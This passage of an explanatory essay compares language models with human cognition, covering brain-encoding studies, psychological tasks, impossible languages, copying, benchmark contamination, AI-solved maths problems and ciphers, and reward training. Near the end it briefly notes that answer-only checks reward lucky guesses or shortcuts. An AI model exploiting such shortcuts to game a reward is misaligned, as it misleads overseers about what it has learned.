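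Both readers and models seem to identify a subject partly by its features, such as being plural. Nobody trained the model on eye movements, so it can't be imitating them. The sentence alone doesn't explain the match, because a system that applied the rules of grammar strictly would ignore "classrooms". This resemblance is more specific than a match in surprisal, but it is still a correlation. The evidence would be more convincing if changing the model's attention changed how it interpreted the sentence.

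### Predicting brain activity

Other researchers compare models with recordings of the brain. In a typical study, people read or listen to text in a scanner that measures blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. The researchers run a language model on the same text and record the activity of one of its layers. For each voxel, they then look for a weighted sum of the model's activity that comes as close as possible to the brain's response. They test these weights on text they had set aside, using the score

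R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 0 means the model's activity did not help predict the brain recordings, and 1 means perfect prediction. The recordings are noisy, so researchers often report the score as a fraction of the highest score the noise allows.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the most influential study of this kind. They compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The largest version of GPT-2 predicted the recordings best and accounted for all the explainable variation in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain works by predicting words. Untrained transformers, with random weights, also predicted the recordings surprisingly well.

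Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, showed that much of this came from how the earlier study chose its test data. In one of the experiments, people read passages of about four sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues picked test sentences at random, so other sentences from the same passage were often in the training data. Brain activity drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the words, so neighbouring readings are similar. Knowing which sentences came from the same passage was therefore enough to guess the missing reading from its neighbours, much as one can estimate the sine of 35 degrees from the entries on either side in a table.

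Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used no information about the words, only which moments were close together in time. It predicted brain activity as well as GPT-2 or better in all three datasets. When the researchers set aside whole passages for testing instead, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2's score fell but stayed above zero. Models that read from left to right, as GPT-2 does, no longer had a consistent advantage over other designs. Models that take context into account still beat those that give each word a fixed list of numbers.

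In an earlier paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) asked what explained the remaining match. They started with the length of each sentence and its position in the passage, then added more complex features one at a time. The table shows how much of GPT-2's success the features could account for in two experiments.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
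|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also which sense of the word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For an untrained GPT-2, length and position alone accounted for 98% in the first experiment and 100% in the second. An untrained network can reflect a sentence's length because its activity for each token is slightly positive on average, so the summed activity is larger for longer sentences.

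Length and position are confounds, but the fixed word lists are less trivial because they record roughly what each word means, which a brain must represent somehow to understand a sentence. A dictionary also records word meanings, though, without having any procedure for reading. Feghhi and colleagues add that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with more recordings from each person.

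Yang, He and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, a study of people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Model activity predicted responses across much of the brain, in largely the same places for all three languages. The pattern hardly changed from layer to layer, whereas deeper layers should have matched different regions from earlier ones if a model's layers corresponded to successive stages of human processing. Context-sensitive model activity added some information of its own but didn't consistently predict responses better than fixed word lists, which differs from what Hadidi and colleagues found. Surprisal didn't explain which layers matched best.

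Some of the match between language models and brain activity remains after the obvious controls. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) removes the effect of how fast the words arrive and finds that surprisal still modestly predicts activity in the brain's language network. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trains a model to match the brain less well. The match fell significantly, but the model's ability to predict words did not change significantly. So that ability doesn't seem to depend on whatever produces the match, though other language skills might.

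*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* finds that the brain responses to stories that language models fail to predict mostly concern social and emotional matters and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 further on those subjects improved its match with brain responses. That would make sense if the match depends largely on what a model has learned about the subject.

### Sripada's case for cognitive cousins

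Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at Michigan who works with Lewis, thinks the resemblance goes deeper. In 2026 he said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, that models and people may well be "cognitive cousins". He relies on effects that psychologists have studied for decades and can partly explain, because he doesn't think that counting similarities and differences in behaviour will settle the matter. For example, when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the mistake reveals little about its cognition, because the model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters.

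Sripada says that language models, or models that also process images, show the following effects found in people. People stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". (The sentence means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell.) People who memorise a list remember the first and last words best, and recalling one word tends to bring back the next. People quickly spot a green L among red Ls, but take longer to find it among red Ls and green Ts. Since psychologists know something about what causes these effects in people, he infers that similar mechanisms are at work in the models.

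Some of these effects could have a different explanation. Another of his examples, "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran", is grammatical but so hard to follow that writers avoid sentences like it. Human writing would therefore contain very few of them, and a model trained on it might handle them badly even if its memory worked nothing like a person's.

Sripada's laboratory gave a small Google model, Gemma 2B, the prompt "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", which the model tends to complete with "red". The team then added a rule before the prompt that swapped red and blue. This imitates the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink despite the habit of reading the word. Sripada reports separate paths through the network for the habitual answer and for the rule. Making the rule very long, which should strain a person's memory,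 weakened only the rule's path and hurt performance only when the two answers conflicted. Further training could also strengthen the habit, with the effects he expected.

He relates this to fast and slow thinking. The model recalls facts stored in its weights, such as Michael Jordan's sport, almost automatically, whereas it has to work out a new rule from the prompt. He once assumed that evolution built this division into the brain, but he now thinks prediction can produce it, because Gemma 2B shows it after learning only to predict text.

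Sripada also compares transformers with production systems, a leading type of model in cognitive science. A production system has a central record of the current state and a large set of rules of the form "if the state has this feature, do that". A robot that makes tea this way might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it". If someone dropped ice into the kettle, this robot would cope, but one following a fixed list of steps might not. Sripada compares the central record to the list of numbers that a transformer revises layer by layer. He interprets both attention's matching of queries with keys and the feed-forward part as graded versions of if-then rules.

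Shalizi recognised kernel smoothing in this same formula, and others saw a store of memories in it. All three readings fit the mathematics, so we can't conclude from the formula that a transformer thinks in rules. Sripada also points out that the model didn't learn this structure, because engineers built it in. He finds it striking that they arrived at it without looking to psychology.

### The same effect with different errors

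Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, give reasons to doubt that similar effects in models and people imply similar mechanisms. They ran text versions of 13 psychological tasks on 54 open models and compared the results with human data. In one task, 2-back, the subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Across the tasks, the models often showed an effect in the same direction as people but made quite different errors.

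| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: gives the word itself when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| 2-back: reports a match for an ordinary non-matching letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Repeats nine digits forwards | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Repeats three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |

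People and models were both more likely to report a false match when a letter had appeared recently in the wrong place. But the models also reported many false matches for letters that should not have confused anyone, so the shared effect by itself does not show that people and models remember letters in the same way.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both the models and the people. The models had no time limit and could still see the earlier letters and digits, but 51 of the 54 had to answer without reasoning first, and the strongest current models were not tested. Sripada could also reply that a stronger effect may come from the same mechanism, as a tired person may do worse on the Stroop task than a rested one. However, the size of the effect doesn't follow a simple pattern even within one family of models. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which used a separate Stroop-like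 test, found that training to follow instructions increased the interference in Gemma 2's two-billion-weight model and reduced it in the nine-billion-weight one.

A dispute about reasoning models shows why it matters whether researchers intervene. De Varda and colleagues found that the more tokens a model wrote before answering a question, the longer people took over the same question, and they concluded that the effort of thinking was similar for both. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made one of OpenAI's open models reason for longer or shorter on six of the same tasks, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit ones, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model had simply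 learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

They also mention Centaur, a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychological experiments. In a memory test, it repeated 256 digits perfectly. By Vankov and colleagues' standard, Sripada's crayon experiment is better than most of the evidence he lists, because his team changed the conditions and the model responded as a person might.

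### Languages that nobody speaks

Some researchers have compared how models and people acquire language by asking what each can't learn. Chomsky holds that people are born with a mental system for language that makes some grammars easy to learn and others practically impossible. For instance, no known language shows that a verb is plural by placing a marker exactly four words after it. In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that language models learn such impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that linguists can therefore learn nothing from them.

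Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* describes a 2020 experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers made three artificial languages by altering English text. For one of them, they cut every sentence at a random point and reversed the words after the cut. Networks trained on these languages did nearly as well on tests of their grammar as a network trained on English, but the networks were an older type than transformers.

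Julie Kallini and colleagues applied the same idea to small transformers in 2024, using a dozen languages. One language swapped the second and third words in every group of three, so "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" became "The to keys the are cabinet on table the". Others reversed whole sentences or shuffled their words at random. The language closest to English, called word hop, changed only how verbs were marked. "He runs to the station before breakfast" would become "He run to the station before", followed by a special character and then "breakfast".

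Except for the random shuffle, every language carried the same information as English, so a predictor with unlimited ability would find them all equally easy. But the transformer trained on English learned faster and ended up better at predicting words than all the others except the one trained on word hop, which was about as good. Few predictions depend on how a language marks its verbs, however, and when the researchers tested verb marking specifically, word hop was much harder to learn than English.

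So transformers do prefer some languages to others, and their preferences partly match ours. Kallini and colleagues explain these preferences by information locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to be close together. Shuffling moves such words apart. The linguist Tim Hunter was not convinced that this is the same preference as the human one. He proposed another artificial language that is more like real languages than word hop is, but that he expects to be harder for networks to learn. If he is right, the transformers' order of difficulty would differ from ours in the cases that linguists care about.

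The evidence about people is also limited. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes an experiment from the 1990s in which researchers taught an invented language to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. Neither he nor the comparison groups could learn the rules that ignored sentence structure. In a later study, a brain region associated with grammar became more active when people applied rules based on structure and less active when they applied rules based on counting words. Both experiments leave open whether people could work out rules that ignore structure by other means.

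The difference in the amount of data is much clearer. Sripada estimates that a child needs about 100 million tokens of language to become fluent, while a model needs 100 to 300 billion, at least a thousand times as many. He calls this an embarrassment for his position. The order of learning may be more alike. Chemla and Nefdt mention a 2023 study in which models, like children, learned verb agreement in plain statements before they learned it in questions. But it is unclear whether a "young" model is one that has seen less text or one that has seen simpler text.

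### A shared mechanism or a shared task

Chemla and Nefdt argue that none of these resemblances is much evidence of how people learn language. Companies and universities have tried a huge number of designs and kept the ones that did best on tests of language. The surviving models have therefore been optimised twice, by training and by a process like natural selection among designs. Such a model's success in learning English doesn't show that a learner without special biases could do the same, because engineers selected the model's biases for that purpose. For the same reason, Chemla and Nefdt are not surprised that transformers learn English more easily than shuffled English.

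Their argument also applies to failures. When linguists publish a test that models fail, developers try to make the next models pass it, so a later pass is as much evidence about how the models were selected as about what the text can teach. Futrell and Mahowald would probably accept much of this, since they don't claim that models learn as children do. The argument is less damaging to their view that models show what a suitable learner can learn from language statistics.

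It is also less damaging to Sripada, who distinguishes how a mind acquires its contents from how those contents end up organized. He accepts that models acquire theirs very differently from humans. He uses an idea from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins to explain why the organization might still be similar. A hard, general problem has fewer solutions than an easy one, so different systems are more likely to arrive at the same solution, as in the argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Sripada adds that if both systems already have the structure of a production system, even fewer solutions are available.

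He could also answer Chemla and Nefdt that nobody selected models for stumbling over the sentence about the horse and the barn, or for dividing their attention where readers slow down, so if these effects appeared, engineers didn't put them there on purpose. Chemla and Nefdt argue that many different computations can produce the same behaviour, but that two systems that behave alike must represent some of the same things, so some match with the brain is certain in advance. They doubt that anyone knows how close a match would be enough, since even two human brains don't match perfectly.

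Chemla and Nefdt also point to a clear difference between models and people. Researchers can search for strings of tokens that get a better answer from a model than a normal question does. For example, the best prompt for finding a country's capital may be three tokens that make no sense to any reader, followed by the country's name. Chemla and Nefdt describe this as a secret language that models learn along with English. It suggests that a model's procedure responds to things a person would never notice. But the search often uses the model's weights, and nobody can search a human brain that way, so we don't know whether equally strange input would work on people.

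If hard problems have few solutions, more capable models should resemble people more. Sripada says that larger models tend to match the brain better. But larger models' surprisals fit readers worse, and in Hou and colleagues' tasks larger models were not consistently closer to people. Networks do addition in their own way, but this doesn't show that hard problems have many solutions, because addition may be an easy problem.

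A shared task and shared data can explain most of the resemblance without a shared mechanism. Any person or model that predicts English well has to take into account that "keys" is plural and what "butter" means, whatever procedure they use. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) links a model's match with the brain to the languages it was trained on, which fits this explanation. The best candidates for a shared mechanism are the few cases where people and models make the same mistake because of something the task doesn't require them to use, such as the plural noun "classrooms" in "The problem in the classrooms were solved by".

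Sripada plans to scan people's brains during tasks like the Stroop test and compare the activity patterns with those in a model. If they match, he will need to check, as Hadidi and colleagues did, whether something much simpler would have matched just as well.

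## How far models go beyond their training text

Researchers can learn something about how a language model solves problems without looking inside it, by giving it problems unlike those in its training text and seeing where it fails. In the same way, trying to look up the sine of 180 degrees reveals the limits of a table that stops at 90.

If a model interpolates, its accuracy should fall as problems become less like those in its training data, and its wrong answers should often be common answers to similar problems. If it has learned how people solve such problems, it should make mistakes mainly where people do and handle a change of rules that a person could easily follow. If it uses a different method, it may do very well on a wide range of problems but fail where a person wouldn't expect it to, as the transformers that tracked shuffled objects did on long sequences.

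These predictions overlap. When inputs have many dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the stored examples, so an input should count as unlike them only if it differs in the features that matter. A model can also handle unfamiliar situations without a consistent picture of them, as the taxi model trained on random walks handled detours.

### How much generated text is new

If models mostly copied, we could learn nothing about their methods from their good writing. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) checked whether they do in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* They tested GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages, and three smaller models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They gave each model the beginnings of 1,000 texts it had not seen and had it continue each one for about 1,000 words. They then searched the training text for every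 word sequence in the models' continuations and in the human ones.

In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, 17% to 22% were new in the models' text and 31% in the human text. Most sequences of five or more words were new for every model, and beyond six words the models repeated the training text less than people did. Fewer than 5% of ten-word sequences were copies.

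But GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training text. The copied passages that McCoy and colleagues examined had appeared there more than ten times on average, while a random passage of 100 words usually appears once. Wikipedia, for example, has 159 articles about different years of one rowing race that share a lot of wording. A model that has seen the same text many times can evidently use it as a lookup table.

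The novelty of long sequences is weaker evidence against a table than it looks. A program that picks each word by looking up the previous two in a list of three-word sequences never writes a new three-word sequence, but it soon writes ten-word sequences that nobody has written before. Short sequences are therefore more informative, and the models produced new ones less often than people did. This was partly because the standard way of generating text considers only the 40 most probable words at each point. When the researchers sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, even short sequences were new more often than in human text, but the writing was worse.

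The words that GPT-2 invented are better evidence. They were well formed 96% of the time, compared with 99% for new words in human text. When the subject was an invented plural noun, the verb agreed with it in 25 of 26 cases, including one where a long clause full of singular nouns separated "the Huamangas" from its verb. A list of short word sequences couldn't produce this agreement. GPT-2 was much worse at acronyms. Only 28% of its new ones suited the phrase they stood for, compared with 81% in human text. For example, it shortened "Extremely Large Interactive Neutrino Experiment" to ELIGO.

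McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 formed words in two ways, by rule and by blending. After a text that mentioned a "LHAW", a word that never occurred in training, GPT-2 wrote "LHAWs". It had no stored examples of similar words to imitate, so it probably added the "s" by rule. But after a text about a torero, or bullfighter, it wrote "tearingros" and "tearsros", apparently by replacing "tore" with other forms of the verb "tear". English has no rule for this, and it looks very much like blending.

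### Matching a model's choices with word counts

A model could write new sentences while relying on little more than how often words follow one another. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how well simple frequency rules describe a transformer's predictions. Each rule uses up to seven of the latest tokens, keeping some, dropping others and replacing others with a wildcard that matches anything. It then counts which tokens followed the resulting pattern in the training text.

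Suppose a story has reached "the tired dog". If the training text contains this phrase four times, followed by "slept" three times and "barked" once, the rule that keeps all three words gives "slept" a probability of 0.75. A rule with a wildcard in place of "tired" also counts phrases like "the brown dog" and "the happy dog". If 80 of 200 such phrases continue with "barked", this rule gives "barked" a probability of 0.4, which may well be higher than for any other word.

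Nguyen trained a transformer on simple children's stories and tested it on 100 new ones. For each token, he searched 378 rules for the one whose probabilities came closest to the model's. The best rule and the model ranked the same token as most likely about 79% of the time. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction and could choose a different one for every token, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that models rely on surface statistics. When he used one fixed rule, which looks for the longest recent sequence that also occurs in the training text, agreement on the children's stories fell to 56.7%. Much of the skill lies in choosing which words to ignore, and the rules don't explain how the model does this. In kernel smoothing, the similarity measure determines that choice. Nguyen calls his result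 a description rather than an explanation, and he thinks leading models go well beyond rules of this kind.

Early in training, the model's predictions also became more like those of rules that use only a few tokens. Later they moved away from these and became more like those of rules that use six or seven. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), transformers learned arbitrary word-sequence frequencies less well than a program that simply counts. If transformers were mainly tables of word sequences, we would expect them to do better.

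### Changing the rules of a familiar problem

Another kind of test keeps the method for solving a problem but changes one of the rules. The best-known examples date from 2023 and 2024, when models were still trained mostly to predict human text. They are useful evidence of what those models had learned, but a poor guide to what current models can do.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 tasks in this way. One was addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 47 plus 38, adding 7 and 8 gives fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so the 6 is written down and the 1 is carried. Adding 4, 3 and 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86 instead of 85. Someone who adds in columns has to change only one number in the procedure. Stored decimal sums are much less helpful. So are the circles of 10 and 100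 that researchers found in smaller models, because base 9 would need circles of 9 and 81.

The table shows how often GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly when the researchers told it to think step by step.

| Base | No examples | After 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could mostly use the notation, since it named the next number in base 9 correctly in 90% of cases. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare, as expected if its skill depended on how much similar text it had seen. But stored decimal sums could not explain why 16 examples more than doubled its score in base 9. It must have had a more general way of adding that it did not reliably use. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that one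 model can both reason and recite.

Wu and colleagues found similar drops on other tasks, including chess. GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether a four-move opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it could correctly say where the pieces stood. People might also do worse in a hurry, but Wu and colleagues expect them to manage with enough time.

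Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers, producing 50 versions of the set. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

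They also point to how much scores varied between versions. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. Much of this could be luck. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18. The range would be smaller if the model always solved some templates and usually failed others, but a gap of 12 points is no proof of fragile reasoning. The lower average is better evidence, and it may mean that some of the original questions were in the training text.

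Adding an irrelevant detail reduced accuracy far more, by over 65% for one model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern matching, since most problems in the training text mention a number only if the solution needs it. That seems right, but a schoolchild who has learned the same convention might make the same mistake, so the error doesn't distinguish models from people very well.

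### When the right answer is an improbable one

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. The letter-counting result for 29 and 30 is one example. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

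In one test, o1 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when they were likely pieces of text and only 47% when they were very unlikely. It also used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones.

This doesn't mean that o1 was not following a procedure. Suppose a model carries out the steps with some errors and combines the result with its expectations about text:

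odds for an answer = odds from text alone × strength of the evidence from decoding

If the decoding favours the right message over a similar wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in text, the model will favour the wrong one by 5 to 1. If the decoding were perfect, the evidence would be so strong that the model's expectations about which messages are likely would not matter. The effect of probability therefore suggests that the decoding steps are unreliable and the expectations are strong. A person decoding by hand would probably show some of the same effect, because slips are easier to notice when the message is supposed to make sense.

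On rare versions of common tasks, o1 was much better than earlier models. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% versus 100%), though it needed far more tokens. Some gaps between common and rare versions returned when the task was harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid these effects by handing the work to a program that runs exact code, in which case the algorithm would exist, but outside the network.

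### Test questions with near-copies in the training text

All these tests assume that researchers know what is unfamiliar to a model. But a test question can differ from a training example only in its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such matches in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example was enough to solve the question.

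The researchers searched 260 GB of text, including all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first stage. For each test question, they found the most similar training examples and used another language model to judge whether they duplicated the question. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. The standard methods for removing test questions from training data look for matching strings of text, and none of them alone caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

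Some overlap between training data and test problems is almost unavoidable for simple exercises. One MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such a function. A human programmer will probably have seen one too. The more interesting question is how much training on duplicates helps with other problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on text that was similar but not duplicate had almost no effect. At a realistic rate of four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. But the training mostly did not help with related tests.

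A table of answers would have helped only with the half of the questions it contained, while a general method of reasoning should also have helped with the related tests. The model seems to have learned something in between, a procedure that works for one kind of question. The evidence that this procedure doesn't help with other kinds is a little weak, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the test that the researchers compared with MuSR, and even a useful skill might not have raised its score.

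Developers may not notice during training that test questions have leaked into the data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased questions from a science test had entered the model's training data, and that its score on that test rose slowly, which looked just like real improvement.

### Problems with no answer to look up

Open mathematical problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has written down their answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to 372 long-standing problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company had given its AI agents about 4,000 problems, and that a solution took on average as much computing as three hours of reasoning by one of its public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi) reports that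 most of the solutions needed only a single prompt, and that the solved problems included 90 of the 500 leading open problems on one list.

The solutions fill more than 700 papers in fields including algebra, geometry, probability and logic. According to Hindustan Times, experts had failed for decades to solve many of the problems.

These results rule out the simplest version of the table view. A model can't retrieve a proof that doesn't exist, and it can't average existing proofs into a correct new one, because changing a single step usually makes a proof invalid. A computer program has checked every step of the proofs for 127 of the 372 problems. *Slopocalypse*, a mathematics blog post that is very critical of the release, suggests the model may have drawn on mathematicians' private work. That could matter for some of the problems, but it is hard to believe that mathematicians had unpublished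 solutions to hundreds of famous problems across all the main fields.

The model had been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and it may have solved these problems by putting known techniques together in a new order, much as human mathematicians usually do. That would still leave most of the achievement unexplained, because there are far too many combinations to try them all. If there are 1,000 known techniques and a proof uses ten of them in sequence, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and trying a trillion every second would take about 32 billion years. A model that succeeds within hours must have a very good way of choosing what to try, and nobody has examined that process in the way that researchers have examined how models do addition.

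Some evidence suggests that the needed combinations were easier to find than people thought. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten other problems. Two models that were already public then solved one of them too, in ordinary chat windows, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The problem may have stayed open partly because nobody had asked a model to solve it. Other evidence points to methods that were at least new to the field. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

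The October results also include major proofs, which take more insight than searching for counterexamples. The one thezvi puts first is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Earlier proofs ruled out zeros only in a region that grows thinner as one moves up the plane, while the new one rules them out in a whole strip. The strip is infinitely long, so no search through separate cases could have established this.

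OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it received, and the company has not said which ones it tried and failed to solve. It would be good evidence for recombination if those problems all needed a kind of idea that is absent from the literature, whereas a limit on search would be more likely if they were simply longer. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from the successes, because the model's reasoning is public for only ten of them.

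### Reading old ciphers

Ciphers are another case where the answer was missing but much of the method was known. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reports that people have used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, says AI has cracked most of the list since mid-September.

The best-documented solution combined retrieval and calculation. In 1809, Napoleon's stepson sent a coded letter to a general on the Adriatic coast. It has about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, and common letters of the alphabet have several signs each so that counting signs reveals less. The engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a poor scan of it. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the model searched the web and found a partial key that a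 historian had compiled but never linked to this letter. The key explained 33 of the signs, which account for about a third of the text, and the model then worked out the rest. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) adds that the model helped build a computer program for this, and that some signs stood for whole French words.

Nobody had published a reading of the letter, but historians can check this one against Napoleon's own instructions about what it should contain. A rough calculation also shows why a wrong solution is unlikely. If each of the 155 kinds of sign could stand for any of 10,000 letters, syllables or words, there are 10⁶²⁰ possible keys. If a wrong key has one chance in ten of giving something sensible at each sign, it has one chance in 10¹³⁰⁰ of making sense throughout. No key should therefore work except the right one and small variations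 on it.

For a short message with 100 signs of 60 kinds, however, the same reasoning gives 10²⁴⁰ keys and about 10¹⁴⁰ sensible readings. This may be one reason some ciphers on Tomokiyo's list remain unsolved. He says there is less data to help solve them.

Decoding a message from the First World War required even less that was new, because the cipher system and the key were both known and only had to be connected with the message. The German ADFGVX cipher replaces each character with two letters, writes these in rows under a key word, and puts the columns in the alphabetical order of the key's letters. With the key CANDY, for example, the row AGXGD becomes GAGXD. The French had broken the system in 1918, but one message from that November stayed unread until GPT-6 Astra decoded it. Hackaday's *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (2026) explains that its key was one that the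 Germans were thought to have introduced only in December. The message describes a British ship's movements near Sevastopol, which match the ship's known positions.

As with the page of hashes, the solver in these cases had to work backwards from what the writer produced. Expecting sensible text helps here because, when the key is missing, the main clue is that the message should make sense. In the tests of o1, the same expectation led the model astray because the shift was fixed and the message could be nonsense.

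### Learning from what works

The three views are about whether a network trained on the outputs of a process learns that process. Training by reward changes the question, because the model also learns from its own attempts. It attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models like o1 as the result of a shift from only minimising prediction errors towards maximising reward. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1 broke problems into parts systematically and got almost perfect scores on a Dutch school mathematics exam.

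A small example shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose 90% of the solutions in human text use a method that works half the time, and 10% use one that always works. A model that predicts the text perfectly will use the two methods in the same proportions, because that gives the lowest loss. Now let it attempt problems, keep only the correct solutions, and retrain it to match those. Each method's new share is

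new share = old share × success rate / total success rate

After one round, the better method's share rises from 10% to 0.10/0.55, or 18%. After four rounds it is 64%, and after ten it is over 99%. The model has moved far from what people usually do without being shown any better examples than it already had.

The formula also implies that a method whose share is zero stays at zero, so the model has to stumble on a method before reward can reinforce it. Most of the steps the model is likely to try come from human text, but it can combine them in ways that no person has, and training reinforces the combinations that pass the check. After many rounds, some of what the model has learned comes from its own earlier attempts. No human process produced those answers, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model's mechanism is homologous to one. One can still ask whether the model stores its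 discoveries as separate cases or as a general method.

The kind of check also matters. A program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess or a shortcut as much as sound reasoning. If the program instead checks a proof line by line, it rewards only valid steps, though a mathematician might not think of them.

A program can check a proof, but for many other tasks, such as writing an essay or planning a hospital reform, no existing program can reliably grade the result. Training on these tasks has to rely on what people have written or how they rate the results, and the question of whether models learn the human process behind the text still applies. If training with rewards takes models furthest beyond human text, they should improve faster on tasks where a program can check the answers. Such a gap would be weak evidence, though, because companies may also put more effort into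 tasks they can measure, and progress on those tasks is easier to see.

Hindustan Times describes an open letter in which a group of Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of research without adding to anyone's understanding. A proof checker doesn't measure whether a proof is illuminating, so training that rewards only valid proofs doesn't favor proofs that people can learn from. People may still learn from a model's proof, as researchers did when they reused the technique from the unit-distance problem.
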